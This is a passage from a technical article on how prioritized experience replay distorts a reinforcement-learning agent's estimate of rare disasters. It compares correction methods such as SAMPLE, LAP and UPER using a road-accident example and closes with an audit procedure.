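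Designers also choose when the full correction starts. In the original schedule, beta reaches 1 only at the end of training, and in 2026 Ma and colleagues still describe a gradual rise. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) includes a learner that schedules heart scans for children, and its beta reaches 1 within about the first 9 of 30,000 training episodes. The learner also keeps every priority between 0.01 and 10. In the road example, with alpha at 0.6, that cap would cut the accident's share of the draws from 13.7% to 3.9%. Even with beta at 0.4, the learned cost would be 1.8 instead of 3.3, just low enough for the learner to choose the road. But the cap is in units of reward, so it would have no effect if the designers divided all rewards by 100.

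### Restoring the recorded frequencies

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof use priority to choose which action to study, but not which of its outcomes to train on. They propose three methods called SAMPLE, AVG and MODEL.

SAMPLE draws a transition by priority, notes its state and action, and then trains on a random member of the same group. In the notation used earlier, where a group has $n_g$ transitions and a share $s_g/S$ of the total sampling mass, the chance of training on transition *j* is

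$$q(j) = \frac{s_g}{S} \times \frac{1}{n_g}$$

In the earlier example with 100 road drives and 100 detour drives, the road still gets 53% of the draws, but the accident makes up 1% of those draws instead of 13.7%. Every drive in a group has the same importance weight, so with squared loss the road's estimate settles at −1 for any alpha and beta.

AVG replaces the drawn transition's target with an average over its group, or over a random subset of *K* members. If the targets in the group have variance σ², the variance of this average is

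$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{n_g - 1}\right)$$

For 100 road drives, σ² is 99. Averaging ten of them reduces the typical swing in the target from about 10 to 3, and averaging all 100 removes it.

MODEL counts how often each outcome (the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended) followed an action, and draws outcomes in proportion to those counts. It draws all three parts together because combining a reward from one drive with the next state from another could produce an event that never happened.

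The methods also set later priorities differently. SAMPLE bases each trained drive's priority on that drive's own error, so the accident's priority stays at 99 and the learner keeps drawing drives from the road even after the road's estimate is right. AVG measures the error against the averaged target. If it averages the whole group, that error falls to zero once the estimate is right, and the learner can train on something else.

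### Does SAMPLE work?

On the choice between a guaranteed 2 and a 1% chance of 100, all three methods matched uniform replay's average of 1.97, while ordinary prioritized replay averaged 1.59. On FrozenLake, SAMPLE reached the goal in 87% of late test episodes, about the same as uniform replay's 86% and far above prioritized replay's 62%. SAMPLE's average return implies that it fell in about 5% of episodes and timed out in about 8%. The same calculation gives 2% and 36% for prioritized replay, so SAMPLE fell slightly more often but timed out much less.

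Grouping transitions by exact screen is useless in a game where the same screen rarely appears twice. For MinAtar, the researchers trained a separate network on 1.5 million screens from random play to compress each screen into a short code. They then grouped transitions that shared a code and an action. The table shows scores after training with the rare penalties described earlier.

| Game | Uniform | Prioritized | SAMPLE |
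|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.07 ± 0.75 | 6.69 ± 0.39 | 22.80 ± 0.64 |
| Breakout | 13.72 ± 0.14 | 14.69 ± 0.23 | 14.56 ± 0.21 |
| Freeway | 49.14 ± 0.49 | 1.80 ± 0.10 | 38.57 ± 0.90 |
| Seaquest | 26.74 ± 1.55 | 2.12 ± 0.12 | 25.10 ± 2.39 |
| SpaceInvaders | 73.87 ± 1.72 | 19.62 ± 0.63 | 75.64 ± 0.67 |

SAMPLE repaired most of the damage in the four games where prioritized replay had collapsed. It didn't clearly beat uniform replay in any game, and it was clearly worse in Freeway. Freeway also had the smallest median group size, 33 transitions, which may be part of the reason. SAMPLE can't choose among transitions when a group has only one, so an accident alone in its group keeps its full priority.

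Groups that are too broad cause the opposite problem. If the code can't distinguish a collapsed bridge from 99 sound ones, SAMPLE removes the extra draws that would have helped the network learn which bridge to avoid.

### Tuning can do much of the same work

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also compared SAMPLE with ordinary prioritized replay at 16 fixed combinations of alpha and beta, with ten seeds each. The table shows the prioritized learner's average reward on the gamble. An average of 2 means it always took the certain reward, and an average near 1 means it always gambled.

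| | beta 0 | beta 0.4 | beta 0.7 | beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha 0.1 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| alpha 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.87 | 1.93 | 1.96 |
| alpha 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.71 | 1.98 |
| alpha 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.97 |

SAMPLE scored at least 1.96 in every setting. The gap between the methods nearly disappeared at beta = 1, and at alpha = 0.1 it was very small to begin with.

These scores fit the loss theorem well. The theorem implies that the learner overvalues the gamble enough to prefer it when alpha × (1 − beta) is above about 0.18. All six settings above that threshold scored 1.34 or less, and all eight below it scored 1.93 or more. The other two settings, alpha 0.3 with beta 0.4 and alpha 0.6 with beta 0.7, are almost exactly at the threshold and scored 1.87 and 1.71.

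The results on FrozenLake were less clear. At alpha = 0.6 and beta = 0.4, SAMPLE's average return over training was 21 points higher than prioritized replay's, but the interval, adjusted for 48 comparisons across three tasks, ran from −6 to 48. At beta = 1, the advantage shrank to 2 points. With alpha also at 1, prioritized replay was ahead by 10 points, a difference that could also be due to chance. Both methods did badly at alpha = 1, so a learner can still do badly with correct outcome frequencies if it spends too much of its training on a few actions.

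For a learner with squared loss and ordinary batch sizes, the simplest fix is to set beta to 1 from the start, which requires no groups or second network. The sweep covered only the three small tasks, so we don't know whether this would have prevented the collapse in MinAtar.

### Matching the loss to the sampling

Fujimoto and colleagues drop the importance weights and change the loss instead. Their method, Loss-Adjusted Prioritized replay (LAP), uses Huber loss with a threshold of 1 and draws each transition in proportion to the priority

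$$p_i = \begin{cases} |\delta_i|^{\alpha} & \text{if } |\delta_i| > 1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Huber loss gives every error above 1 the same pull, and the extra draws restore part of the difference between a large error and a huge one. Errors below 1 all have the same priority, because squared loss already treats them correctly. A companion method, the Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL), gets the same average update from uniform draws by building the priorities into the loss:

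$$L(\delta) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le 1 \\ \dfrac{|\delta|^{1+\alpha}}{1+\alpha} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where λ is the average priority in the buffer.

The power never exceeds 2, so neither method can exaggerate the road's danger as ordinary prioritized replay does. At alpha = 1, both estimate it exactly. Half of LAP's road draws are then accidents, and each accident lowers the estimate by exactly as much as an uneventful drive raises it. The typical swing in an update is about 2, compared with 10 under uniform replay with squared loss. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that no other combination of sampling and loss with the same average update has less variance.

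Both methods underestimate the danger at lower settings of alpha. With alpha at 0.4, the road's learned cost is 0.06, about a sixteenth of the true cost. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that a value between the mean and the median may be a good compromise, since a network's targets contain errors of their own. But the median drive on this road is uneventful, so the compromise leaves out most of the danger.

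In tests on ten Atari games, LAP beat ordinary prioritized replay on nine, but PAL did worse than prioritized replay on six. On Humanoid, the hardest of five robot tasks, the base learner scored 6,438, and adding prioritized replay lowered its score to 5,629. The learner scored 7,856 with LAP and 8,266 with PAL.

Saglam and colleagues tested LAP independently, using an alpha of 0.4. With one type of learner, LAP had a higher average than uniform replay on seven of eight control tasks. With another, it scored lower than uniform replay on three tasks, with 2,934 against 3,520 on a four-legged robot, 2,324 against 3,026 on a hopping robot and 273 against 282 on a simulated moon landing. The confidence intervals overlap, however. Saglam and colleagues attribute the results on the two robots to the actor-training problem described earlier.

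Their own method draws half of each batch uniformly. For the other half, the critic trains on samples with large errors and the actor on samples with small ones. It had the highest average in 14 of 16 comparisons. None of these tasks was built around a rare random disaster, so the results are weak evidence of whether any of the methods estimates the danger accurately.

### Favouring what the learner can still learn

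Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay (UPER), by Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, tries to avoid spending training on noise that learning can't reduce. Its priority is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{E}{A}\right)$$

where *E* is the uncertainty that more learning could remove and *A* is the variance that would remain. The formula comes from a simple statistical problem. If a learner's uncertainty about an average has variance *E*, and it sees one new outcome with noise variance *A*, this is how much its uncertainty falls, measured as entropy.

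Suppose *E* is 1 for both routes. The road has a variance of 99, so its priority is 0.005. A detour that costs either 1 or 3 with equal chance has a variance of 1, so its priority is 0.35. The learner would find out much more about the detour's average from one more detour drive than about the road's average from one more road drive.

The researchers estimated these quantities by training ten networks that each predict a range of possible returns. *A* is the variance of their combined prediction. *E* is the disagreement among the networks plus the squared distance between their average prediction and the stored transition's target.

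On 57 Atari games, with three seeds each, UPER had a higher median score than an identical group of networks that used TD-error priorities. It did somewhat worse on a few games, such as Breakout and Krull. Two of its most impressive gains were on Asterix and Chopper Command, which the researchers had also used to choose UPER's settings.

UPER's priority depends partly on the distance to the stored target, so it oversamples the accident on the road. Even when all ten networks agree on the correct average and variance, the accident has a squared distance of 9,801 and a priority of 2.3, compared with 1 and 0.005 for an uneventful drive. At alpha = 0.6, the accident makes up 28% of the road's draws, twice its share under ordinary prioritized replay. UPER replays noisy actions less often, but it doesn't remove within-group selection and can make it worse. It still needs full importance weights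 or uniform draws within each group.

### Could a learner dismiss a real disaster as noise?

A learner can't predict which drives will have a random accident, but the average effect of accidents on reward still matters. In a buffer with 100 drives on the road and 100 on that variable detour, ordinary prioritized replay gives the road 53% of the draws once the estimates are right, while UPER gives it about 10%. Drawing the road so rarely would do no harm in a table, where a correct estimate stays correct. In a neural network, however, training on the detour can shift the road's estimate, as the Pong agent's forgetting showed.

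If the networks forget the accident, its error grows and their predicted variance shrinks. Both changes raise the accident's priority, which provides some protection. But the learner updates a transition's priority only when it draws that transition, so the correction could come late.

Outcomes can also look like noise because the learner hasn't yet found what predicts them. If most accidents happen in fog, for example, a learner that hasn't yet learned this would treat the mixture of outcomes as chance. The resulting low priority would slow the learning that could make the accidents predictable. Panahi and colleagues' expected-error priority has a similar weakness, because it too falls once the average looks right.

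A sensible safeguard is to reserve a small, fixed share of every batch for recorded failures, whatever their priority, and to weight their updates to correct for oversampling.

### Learning the whole distribution

Some learners predict a distribution of returns instead of an average. For the road, the distribution could show a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing 100, which is more useful to a cautious designer than the average, −1. But the learner estimates those percentages from its training data. If accidents make up 13.7% of the draws and nothing corrects for this, it learns an accident rate of 13.7%.

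A criterion based only on bad outcomes can magnify the mistake. With the true rate, the average loss over the worst 5% of drives (the conditional value at risk) is 20. With the inflated rate, all of the worst 5% are accidents and the average loss is 100. The designers wanted moderate caution, but the learner is as cautious as one that considers only the worst 1% of drives at the true rate.

A learner can miss a rare disaster even when its frequencies are correct. A common method represents the distribution of outcomes by *m* equally spaced quantiles, the lowest of which marks the worst 1/(2*m*). With 30 quantiles, as in one of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues' tests, the lowest is at 1.7%. An accident with a probability of 1% falls below it, so every quantile would settle at 0 and the road would look perfectly safe. The learner would need more than 500 quantiles to register an accident with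 a probability of 0.1%.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) similarly notes that many such methods work well with enough data, but that researchers had paid little attention to extremely rare catastrophes. One response is to fit a curve to the large losses, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin did for neural networks. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) had already used this approach for a learner that hedges a financial option, and it outperformed common methods that rely only on recorded losses. The curve describes how bad the large losses are, but how often they occur must still be estimated from the data, so if large losses are three times too common in the training data, each extreme loss will look three times too likely.

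Once the frequencies are right, designers can write the caution they want into the objective and see its drawbacks. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, for example, that a fixed risk level can make a learner ignore rare successes. A learner that considers only the worst 5% of outcomes would value a 1% chance of a jackpot at 0, whether the jackpot was 100 or a million. Designers can weigh that drawback before they train the learner, which they can't do when the caution comes from a replay setting.

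### An audit for the road

Suppose a learner has driven on the road 10,000 times and had 100 accidents. To check whether replay has distorted its estimate, its designers could take these steps.

1. **Record natural frequencies.** They count every drive and every accident, including those the buffer later discards. They also set aside a random 1,000 drives, which here include 10 accidents, and never train on them. If someone rebuilds the junction, they start a new count.

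2. **Keep rare failures.** Of the other 9,000 drives, the buffer keeps all 90 accidents but only the latest 1,000 of the 8,910 uneventful ones.

3. **Correct the updates.** Each uneventful drive in the buffer stands for 8.91 real ones. The full weight combines this with the correction for prioritized draws:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number recorded}}{\text{number kept}} \times \frac{1}{N\,P(i)}$$

where the fraction is 1 for accidents and 8.91 for uneventful drives. With squared loss, the learned cost is then 1.

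4. **Compare learned with observed returns.** The 1,000 untouched drives have an average cost of 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8. That is enough to reject a learned cost of 3.3 or 0.12. It wouldn't be enough for an accident that happens once in 100,000 drives, since 1,000 drives would almost certainly include none. Uesato and colleagues warn that a severe enough failure can dominate the true average loss and still be missing from the test data. For such dangers, the designers need their method of testing risky situations more often and weighting the results.

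5. **Vary alpha, beta and the loss.** A learned cost that moves with these settings reflects the training method as well as the road. The designers should test the learner's choices against two detours, one too expensive to be worth taking and one cheap enough that it is.

6. **Report disasters, unnecessary avoidance and task reward together.**

The table shows the results of the fifth step if the buffer held accidents at their true rate of 1%. The right choice would be the road when the detour's penalty is 2, and the detour when its penalty is 0.5.

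| Replay and loss | Learned cost | Detour costs 2 | Detour costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, squared loss | 1.0 | Road | Detour |
| Prioritized, alpha 0.6, beta 0.4, squared loss | 3.3 | Detour (overcautious) | Detour |
| Prioritized, alpha 0.6, beta 1, squared loss | 1.0 | Road | Detour |
| Prioritized, alpha 0.6, beta 0.4, Huber loss | 0.12 | Road | Road (reckless) |
| SAMPLE, squared loss | 1.0 | Road | Detour |
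| SAMPLE, Huber loss | 0.01 | Road | Road (reckless) |
| LAP, alpha 0.4 | 0.06 | Road | Road (reckless) |
| LAP, alpha 1 | 1.0 | Road | Detour |

The test needs both detours because every reckless learner in the table would pass with only the detour that loses more reward, and the overcautious learner would pass with only the one that loses less.

Reporting only accidents would also be misleading. Over 1,000 trips in which each detour carries the higher penalty of 2, the overcautious learner has no accidents, but it makes 1,000 unnecessary detours and its total penalty is 2,000. A learner with an accurate estimate has about 10 accidents, no unnecessary detours and a total penalty of about 1,000. If the designers find 10 accidents unacceptable, they can tell from this result that average penalty was the wrong objective. They can then choose a stricter objective and use it to judge which detours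 are unnecessary.
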